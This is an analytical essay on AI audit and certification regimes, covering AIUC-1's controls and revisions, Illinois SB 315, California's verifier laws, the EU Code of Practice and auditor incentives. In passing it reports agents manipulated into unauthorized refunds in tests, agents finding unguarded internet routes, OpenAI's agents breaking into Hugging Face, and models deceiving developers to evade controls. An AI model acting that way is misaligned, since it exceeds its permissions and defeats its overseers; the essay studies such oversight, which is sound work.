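The standard has about 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each requirement contains one or more controls, the specific things an auditor checks. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund or uses the wrong payment tool.

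| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that restrict the agent to approved tools |
| D003.2 | Limits on the rate or value of transactions |
| D003.3 | Records of the agent's tool calls |
| D003.4 | Human approval for sensitive actions, where the company selects this extra control |
| D004.1 | A test that attempts unauthorized actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope |

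Auditors can check these items against the system itself much more directly than they can check SaferAI's. Suppose a company limits refunds to $200. The auditor can read the limit in the software's settings, and a tester can try to talk the agent into refunding $500. If the agent pays, the control has failed, even if the documents look good.

The company that sells the agent hires an auditor accredited by AIUC. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does these audits, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, which Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, describes as thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. AIUC then reviews the material and issues a certificate valid for 12 months. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, while the controls are audited once a year.

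### Three revisions in 2026

AIUC changed 26 requirements in the first quarter of 2026, 14 in the second and 8 in the third. The January release clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The second-quarter release focused on agents' permissions, third-party risks, and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. The third-quarter release is dated 15 July.

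To calculate turnover from these counts, we need the total number of requirements, but published figures differ. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) gives 51 and mentions that AIUC merged two requirements in the first quarter. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 "controls" for the January version. LatticeFlow is probably counting requirements too, since a single requirement can have four or more controls, and the merger may explain the difference.

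| Release | Requirements changed | Share of 51 | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 26 | 51% | 53% |
| Second quarter | 14 | 27% | 29% |
| Third quarter | 8 | 16% | 16% |

Eight changes would make up a fifth of the list only if it shrank to 40 requirements, so it hardly matters which total is used, even if later releases added or removed a few requirements.

The three releases made 48 changes, but some requirements may have changed more than once. For a company audited in December 2025, between 26 and 48 of the 51 requirements had changed by mid-July. If the changes in each release had been distributed at random, about 36 requirements would have changed.

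Falling turnover could mean the standard is maturing. Auditors who apply a new text soon find unclear or duplicated wording, and a drafter can fix most of it in the first few releases. The drop from 26 to 14 probably reflects this tidying. But turnover would also fall if AIUC had less time to revise the standard as its business grew, or if certificate holders complained about having to keep up. The counts do not distinguish between these explanations, because a reworded sentence and a new duty each count as one change.

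Checking whether new kinds of failure have a matching requirement would be more informative. The July release came too early to reflect most of the agent incidents that companies disclosed between July and October. If AIUC drew lessons from those incidents, the lessons should appear in the release due in mid-October. Many of the incidents happened during testing, which AIUC-1 doesn't cover, but an agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet is also a hazard in a deployed product. A very short list of changes in October would therefore need an explanation.

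One good explanation would be that AIUC had updated its tests instead of the text. It can add a new attack to the scenarios behind control D004.1 without editing the control, so the testing could keep improving while the text stays the same. Outsiders would need a log of changes to both the tests and the text to know whether this is happening.

### One certificate, four later versions

Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 6 May 2026. If the certificate was issued that day and AIUC keeps to its schedule, the certificate's year will run as follows.

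| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | AIUC issues the certificate |
| July 2026 | AIUC releases a new version with 8 changed requirements |
| August 2026 | First quarterly retest |
| October 2026 | New version due |
| November 2026 | Second retest |
| January 2027 | New version due |
| February 2027 | Third retest |
| April 2027 | New version due |
| May 2027 | The certificate expires and a new audit is due |

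The certificate will be four versions behind by the time it expires. If every release changes eight requirements, up to 32 of the 51 will be different, or about 25 if the changes fall at random. If the number of changes halves with each release (8, 4, 2 and 1), at most 15 will be different.

People who use the certificate disagree about which version its holder must meet between audits. The wiki page *AIUC-1* takes "certified" to mean certified against the most recent quarterly version. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. His reading fits the division of work better. It would require Fieldguide to meet the version its auditor used in 2026, and then the version in force at its next audit in 2027.

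The quarterly retests narrow the gap for some requirements. If AIUC adds an attack to its scenarios in July, it can try the attack on Fieldguide's agents in August. But if it adds a requirement about, say, checking suppliers, only the auditor examines the relevant records, and the auditor need not do so until May. A buyer who wants up-to-date information should ask for the latest retest, as Zeltser advises, and for the company's own account of the requirements that have changed since its audit.

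AIUC could remove the ambiguity by printing the version on each certificate. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, it recommends that assurance records state the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and the events that call for reassessment.

### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's answers

Zeltser has three objections to how AIUC-1 is set up. The first is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent," so the company being certified decides what counts as one, which of its agents to submit, and which tools and data flows to include.

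In its July submission, AIUC gave financial regulators advice that contains much of an answer. It proposed defining an agent as software that pursues an externally set goal and can choose and carry out a sequence of actions with some autonomy. It also said that an assessment should describe the whole system around the agent, including model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and the points where a human must approve an action. A change to any of these could trigger a new assessment of the affected controls. If AIUC holds its own clients to this advice, most of the vagueness disappears, although a company with ten agents could still submit only the safest one.

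Zeltser's second objection is that companies choose their own auditors, who have a commercial reason to be lenient. AIUC has two checks on this. It runs the technical tests itself, so a lenient auditor cannot pass an agent that fails them. It also observes new auditors at work. Sensiba received full accreditation in November 2026 only after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, a customer service platform. These checks are weakest where there is little to test, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas.

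Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. arc42's *AIUC-1* also warns that the standard is a commercial initiative by a single small company.

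AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. Whether that is enough depends on the sums involved. As a hypothetical example, suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a certificate, and a careless assessment raises the yearly chance of a claim from 1% to 3%. If the policy pays $1 million, carelessness costs AIUC an expected $20,000, which is less than the fee. If it pays $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000, which gives AIUC good reason to be careful. But if only one in ten certified companies buys the insurance, the average cost per certificate falls to $10,000. AIUC could support its argument by publishing how many certified agents it insures and how much of each loss it bears itself.

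Insurance also covers only the losses named in the policy. Depending on the terms, AIUC might pay nothing if an agent damages a stranger's computer. Fini, which sells AI support agents, tells buyers in *AIUC-1* that conformity with the standard carries "a financial guarantee as well as a paper one." AIUC is more careful in its submission, which says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

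AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence," meaning that many customers could make the same mistake at once. That is a good argument for letting other organizations run the technical tests. BSI, a much larger certification company, now markets the scheme in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, but under the model AIUC described in July, AIUC still does the testing and issues the certificates.

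### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 standards.

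The combination makes sense for buyers because AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent's behavior to SOC 2's review of the company's general controls. The partnership also partly addresses the objection about AIUC's many roles, since accountants must follow professional independence rules that AIUC did not write. It does less to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, which is already a problem with SOC 2. Because "business risk" is narrower than public safety, a clean report would still be poor evidence about severe harm to outsiders.

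The two halves of the offering are revised at very different speeds. In late October 2026 the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, and public comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The comment period alone, about 11 weeks, is almost as long as AIUC's entire revision cycle. In spring 2027, an auditor might well be assessing a company against criteria from 2017 and its agent against criteria only a few weeks old.

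### A standing board for audit standards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues propose a different solution, a permanent board that develops audit methods and standards and updates them as AI changes. They think continuing to publish separate standards is a mistake because this produces inconsistent documents that developers can ignore. The board would set standards for the whole development process as well as the finished product, and would consult the people AI affects as well as technical specialists. They draw on precedents in aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting.

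Accounting is the closest precedent. The AICPA, AIUC's new partner, used to write the standards for auditing listed companies in the United States. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave that job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board also registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The securities regulator appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. Its money comes mainly from fees on listed companies, so it doesn't have to compete for clients.

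An AI board would need similar powers to improve much on AIUC. If it could only publish standards, companies could ignore them or pick an easier one. With the power to inspect auditors, it could find out whether they had examined an agent's logs or only read the company's policy. A comparable limit on members from AI companies and audit firms would also help, but it would be harder to apply because so many people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the developers. The board could write the requirements and let AIUC and its competitors test against them, which would separate two of the roles Zeltser wants kept apart.

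A permanent board can still be slow to revise its standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted many of the AICPA's standards as a stopgap in 2003 and did not replace those on quality control until 2024. Public consultation and the regulator's approval both take time, and a board with legal powers has to draft carefully because a badly worded requirement could expose companies to penalties. To move faster, an AI board could keep the full procedure for general duties and let a technical committee update the tests.

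A government that appoints a board can also tell it to drop a subject, as the White House did with NIST in 2025. And a single board could spread one mistake across the whole industry, a danger that AIUC describes for assurance providers as correlated false confidence. Competing standards reduce this risk, but they also let companies choose the weakest. For severe risks, that seems worse than a shared mistake, because a company that has trouble meeting a strict standard has a strong reason to look for an easier one.

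### What frequent revision costs

Revising a standard quickly makes its results harder to compare over time. Suppose a company meets 35 of 50 items (70%) in one edition. The next edition drops ten items, nine of which the company had met, and adds ten new ones, of which it meets two. On the 40 shared items, the company improves from 26 to 29. Its new total is 31 of 50 (62%), so its score falls by eight percentage points even though it did better on the shared items. The problem is harder to see with certificates, which have no score, but "certified in 2025" and "certified in 2026" still mean meeting different requirements.

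Frequent revision takes up a larger share of a small company's staff time. If it takes ten hours (an invented figure) to understand each changed requirement, adapt the product and collect new evidence, the 48 changes of early 2026 took 480 hours, or 12 weeks of one person's time. A company with 30 employees faces roughly the same work as one with 30,000 if each has one agent. Software can reduce the work for some requirements, and Aguardic separates those from the ones that need evidence produced by people. Sensiba says AIUC-1 overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 on governance and data security, so a company that holds both can reuse part of its evidence.

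Fast revision also leaves less time for criticism. AIUC has to collect proposals, draft the changes, consult and publish within one quarter. It can call on a consortium that, according to Schellman, had more than 60 members in February 2026, all security leaders from large companies. They know what buyers of agents need but are less likely to speak for people harmed by agents. A consumer group with one part-time specialist could respond to a public draft every few years, but would struggle to do so four times a year.

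The most worrying cost is that a drafter could weaken an item without anyone noticing. One way is to reword it, as xAI did when it changed firm commitments in its safety framework to things it "may" do. Another is to make it optional. In AIUC's July submission, quality management, AI risk monitoring and documentation of how the system works are already optional, and a future release could add another requirement to that group without changing the total number of requirements. Merging two requirements can also weaken a standard if the combined text keeps only one of the two duties. There is no evidence that AIUC has weakened its standard in these ways, but it sells certificates to the companies that would benefit from a weaker one.

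### Logs, stable items and expiry dates

A change log is the easiest protection to add. For each change, it should give the old and new wording, the reason, who asked for it, and whether it strengthens, weakens or only clarifies the requirement. Drafters will be tempted to call every change a clarification, so someone outside the organization should check the changes labeled that way. With this log, a reader could learn in minutes how many of the 26 changes in the first quarter of 2026 imposed new duties.

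Drafters can also avoid much of the burden of frequent revision by revising only the items that need it. AIUC-1 contains several kinds of items that could reasonably follow different revision schedules.

| Kind of item | Example | Possible schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational duty | Someone approves changes to the agent (E004.1) | Keep in a stable core and review every three years |
| Technical control | Transaction limits (D003.2) | Review yearly, or sooner if agents gain new kinds of access |
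| Test | Attempts at unauthorized actions (D004.1) | Keep the wording and update the attacks every quarter |
| Numerical threshold | The highest acceptable success rate for those attacks (invented) | Expires after 12 months unless the drafters renew it |

A stable core of items would let buyers compare certificates from different years and assure small companies that most of their paperwork will last. But weak items could stay in the core because nobody wants to reopen them. The drafters should publish results for the core separately from results for the items that change more often, so that a good score on the core cannot hide a poor score on the rest.

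Companies also need to know when each change takes effect. The payment card industry's security standard is a useful model. Its version 4.0 came out in March 2022, the old version remained valid for two more years, and many of the new requirements became mandatory only in March 2025. Three years is too long to wait when someone finds a new way to attack AI agents, but a body that revises quarterly could give companies 90 days to comply with most changes and 14 days for urgent ones.

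Expiry dates are meant to make drafters review an item, but they create a problem if nobody does. If an expired threshold simply disappears, a busy or divided committee can weaken the standard by missing a deadline. If the threshold stays in force unchanged, the date has no effect. A better rule would keep the threshold as a minimum, but have the auditor report it as out of date and stop accepting compliance with it as sufficient evidence. The company would then have to justify its safeguards in some other way until the drafters set a new number, which would give it a reason to press them for one.

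## Audit duties in law and voluntary agreements

A legislature may go years without updating a checklist that a startup could revise every quarter. Legislators who want to require audits of AI developers therefore have to decide how much of the checklist to put in the law and how much to leave to someone else.

### Four ways to write a standard into law

A law can list the checklist items itself, cite one edition of an outside standard, cite whichever edition is current, or require "best practice" without defining it.

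| Wording | Example | How it ages | Who gains discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the law | Illinois lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover | Stays the same until the legislature amends it | Legislators |
| One edition | The EU cites particular editions of technical standards in its Official Journal | Goes stale when a new edition comes out | The committee that wrote the cited edition |
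| The current edition | A Texas law of 2025 refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI | Changes whenever the standard does | The standards body, and anyone who can give it orders |
| Undefined best practice | Illinois requires audits that follow "best practices" | Changes with the profession, but nobody records when | Auditors and developers at first, courts later |

Listing the items or citing one edition of a standard suits a law with penalties, because companies know in advance what an auditor will check. Citing whichever edition is current avoids tying the law to an outdated version, but the legislature gives up control over what the law requires. If NIST drops topics from its risk management framework, as the White House told it to in 2025, a state that requires companies to follow the current framework will no longer require those topics, even though its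 legislature never voted to remove them.

A requirement to follow undefined best practice lasts because it is vague, but in the same year, one auditor may take it to mean reading a developer's test reports and another rerunning the tests. The developer might not learn who was right until a court decided.

A law can also accept an outside text conditionally. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's rules if the federal text requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. If the federal text later falls short of that standard, the agency must update its guidance. This takes more work than citing whichever edition is current, but it prevents the federal government from weakening the Illinois rules by changing its own.

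### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

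The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer," meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells little would therefore be exempt from the audit, although it would still have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents.

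A model that crosses the threshold of 10^26 computing operations stays a frontier model however outdated it becomes, which is not the case under Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI. A more efficient model with the same abilities may never count as one.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards
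- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards when a model crosses a threshold
- reviewing the safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight

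The annual audit covers the developer's compliance with the whole section of the law that contains this list. The auditor would check, for instance, that the developer followed its framework, explained any material change within 30 days and summarized its risk assessments when it released a new model. The auditor's report must say whether the developer "substantially complied," describe and explain material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail.

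The Illinois audit will be good evidence of whether developers keep their promises but weak evidence of whether those promises are adequate. If a company's framework commits it to having a safety committee review test results before every release, the auditor could ask for the minutes and find that one model was released without a review. The audit report would then include the lapse, the company's explanation and a recommendation. But the auditor could find full compliance even if the company has set its capability threshold so high that no model will ever cross it, because the law requires the company to describe how it sets thresholds and does not specify where they should be.

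The first auditors may also have little to examine. Under the Illinois law, the duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor who begins work in early 2028 will find almost no record of compliance. But most large developers already publish frameworks, and the auditor could look at how they followed those.

The incident rules may already need an update. Within days of the signing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the Illinois law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. So is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly conclude that a break-in that injured nobody fits neither description. The agency can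 recommend amendments in its annual reports, the first due by January 2029.

### Who may do the audit, and who sees the result

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had hired such specialists for earlier projects could probably meet this requirement, even if it had never audited a frontier developer.

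Under the independence rules, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. California's AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors from 2029, covers more ways an auditor can lose independence.

| Situation | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has a financial interest in the developer | Banned | Banned if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
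| The auditor helped design the controls under review | No specific rule | Banned |
| A member of the audit team seeks a job with the developer during the audit | No specific rule | Banned |
| A member of the team worked on the same subject for the developer within the past 12 months | No specific rule | Banned |

Illinois could close these gaps by copying the California rules, which don't depend on unsettled science. Until then, readers will have to rely on the audit report, which must disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them.

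The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. But the law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to hold some. An explicit right of access would be better, because without one, developers decide what the regulator can read about their own failures.

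### "All liability and no standards"

Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it and called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards." The law's text supports part of this criticism.

The law's penalties for developers are modest. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Auditors face no penalty under the law. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, although it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework.

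The complaint about standards confuses the criteria a company will be judged against with the methods an auditor will use to judge it. Illinois sets the criteria through its ten topics and the developer's own framework. For methods, it requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but defines neither term.

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters useful in any audit, such as planning, evidence and supervision, but they don't help an auditor decide whether a developer tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The AICPA's attestation standards, which auditors use for SOC 2 reports, would fit better. They require criteria that are objective, measurable and complete, so an accountant who applied them strictly might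 refuse to give an opinion on a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

The law penalizes developers that fail to obtain the required audit, and they can fairly object that a company could hire a firm in good faith and later learn that the attorney general considers the firm's methods inadequate. The legislature could have reduced this risk by requiring someone to write an auditing standard before 2028. The lack of a standard is a reason for leniency about audit methods in the first years, but audits should still be required because auditors can already check some things, such as whether a committee met or a company published a required report.

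Developers can also prepare. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the duty begins.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations," private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and best practice change. It can set procedures for suspending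 a verifier for failings such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses.

The original plan gave the state a larger role. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes an early 2026 version that would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission. A California Assembly analysis of that plan refers to audits against an "advanced safety standard." In the final law, the agency decides who is qualified to verify, and the verifiers largely propose how to do it. This should help methods keep up with the models, because a verifier can change a test faster than a commission could. But two designated verifiers could apply tests of very different difficulty.

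AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covered audits are those of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This is narrower than the general ban on unregistered AI audits that Transparency Coalition describes. Covered audits would probably include checking whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires, but probably not measuring whether a model can write malware if the measurement is unrelated to a legal requirement.

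Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" to the extent that appropriate ones are available. Unlike the Illinois wording, this allows for the possibility that none are. The law also requires auditors to report what they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. This is a good rule for a new profession because it lets readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one even without an agreed method.

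Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's rules, including the AICPA's code of conduct. This avoids duplication, but it also gives the AICPA influence over who can audit AI in California while the AICPA markets its own AI assurance product with AIUC.

Virginia has done less. HB 797 would originally have had a state agency license verifiers (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). The version that passed only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must consider whether there are measurable indicators of risk, which existing standards apply and what a scheme would cost. If it recommends a framework for verifiers, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

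The first Illinois audits will probably take place before a state has approved any of the auditors. Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, the same month California's criteria for verifiers are due. California will then need more time to designate verifiers, and its registry opens a year later.

### Europe waits for its standards

The European Union has tried both waiting for standards and going ahead without them. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on a Code of Practice until the European standards bodies finish a formal standard. Independent experts drafted the Code in less than a year, and it came out in July 2025, a few weeks before developers' duties under the Act began. The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so the requirement rises as testing improves. The EU's AI Office has discretion to judge whether a developer's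 methods still qualify.

The Code also allows for a shortage of auditors. Developers whose models pose systemic risk generally have to let qualified outsiders evaluate those models. One exception covers developers that looked early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The exception is realistic, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny could search halfheartedly, so the AI Office should ask whom the company approached and what terms it offered.

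For "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU relied on formal technical standards. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Without a standard, it has to work out its own way to show compliance. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the EU then postponed the duties. The start date for the main group moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

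High-risk duties apply mostly to particular uses of AI rather than to frontier models, but their 16-month delay shows the risk of making a law depend on a standard that does not exist yet. During the delay, people who apply for jobs through AI software will lack protections that legislators had already approved. Company employees sit on the committees that write the standards, so the regulated industry also gains some influence over when the law takes effect, even if nobody delays on purpose. The arrangement for general-purpose models is better because an interim text applies from the start and a formal standard replaces it when ready.

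### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on frontier AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking.
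2. An internal team determines whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The second layer resembles the internal audit item on SaferAI's list, on which OpenAI and Meta both scored 0%. If the two companies carry out the accord, it will change how they work.

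But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no supervising agency. It does not specify who qualifies as an external auditor, what independence requires, what the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so unless they involve others, the companies under audit will write the standards for their own auditors.

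Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor, leaving customers and regulators unsure how much to trust either. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. Her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit if developers had to hire accredited firms. Her criticism is still correct, and requiring each report to state an assurance level would be a simple first step toward addressing it.

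The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. A bipartisan pair of federal legislators has published a draft bill that goes further on auditors. According to DLA Piper, the bill would require large frontier developers to hire verifiers licensed and overseen by the federal government.

### Do paid auditors have a reason to be strict?

Most of these schemes let the developer choose and pay its auditor. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares such auditors to credit rating agencies, as Zeltser does for AIUC. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank that disliked one agency's rating of a package of loans could go to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government certification, as licensed AI verifiers would. An agency lost revenue immediately when customers left, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later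 and never threatened its survival.

Scholl thinks the incentives could be worse for AI. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, because they could lose the building. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He also doubts that fines will deter auditors. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 penalty.

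Supporters of private verifiers answer that the government would still set the safety outcomes and could withdraw a license. The most prominent is Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that proposed California's SB 813 and welcomed Virginia's law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers would keep technical facts separate from political decisions. He adds in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that verifiers give companies a credible way to show that their safeguards work. A related proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic would let private regulators impose their own penalties.

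Supporters also argue that auditors will be careful in order to protect their reputations. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. Scholl replies that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because so few are left. Andersen also collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money. Reputation may discipline auditors when failures are small and frequent, but it is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe so rare that it might not happen while a careless auditor is still in business.

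Shopping for an auditor can help a weak developer pass even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four auditors use different methods, and each has a 70% chance of rejecting the developer. If a regulator assigns one at random, the developer has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can try all four and publish the best result, and the auditors' judgments are independent, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%.

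Random assignment would prevent this. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve, but that seems too pessimistic. A regulator could assign more work to verifiers whose findings are confirmed when someone else repeats the audit, so that they compete for the regulator's approval rather than the developer's. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and a similar fee could pay for assigned auditors. A milder remedy would be to require developers to disclose every auditor they approached or dismissed.

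One of Scholl's concerns about the proposals he criticizes is that they give partial protection from liability to developers that opt in. The final version of California's SB 813 avoids this problem by letting a court consider an audit as evidence without treating it as settling the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer.

### Who could do the work

In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, the policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says he expects developers to consider the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) as auditors. He also mentions members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of smaller research organizations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi. The accounting firms know how to examine internal controls but may lack people who understand frontier models, while the evaluators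 have the opposite problem. Teams drawn from both groups would make sense, and the Illinois competence rule allows them.

Apollo's work at OpenAI took up to 24 person-months for four claims, which gives a rough idea of the labor involved. If eight developers (an invented number) needed an Illinois audit and each audit took 24 person-months, the work would occupy 16 people for a year. If covering all ten topics doubled the labor, it would occupy 32. A large accounting firm could easily supply that many auditors, but not that many specialists in frontier safety, and a small research group would have to drop most of its other work.

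States also need staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for the study that will advise legislators on the framework. At $100 an hour, that buys 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. Illinois can recover its costs from developers, so it could afford to hire a technical team.

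Trial audits in 2027 would be a cheap way to find out how much the choice of auditor affects the results. An accounting firm and a research group could separately audit the same developer against the ten Illinois topics and publish where they disagreed. The state would then know which topics need a written method before the first mandatory audits begin.
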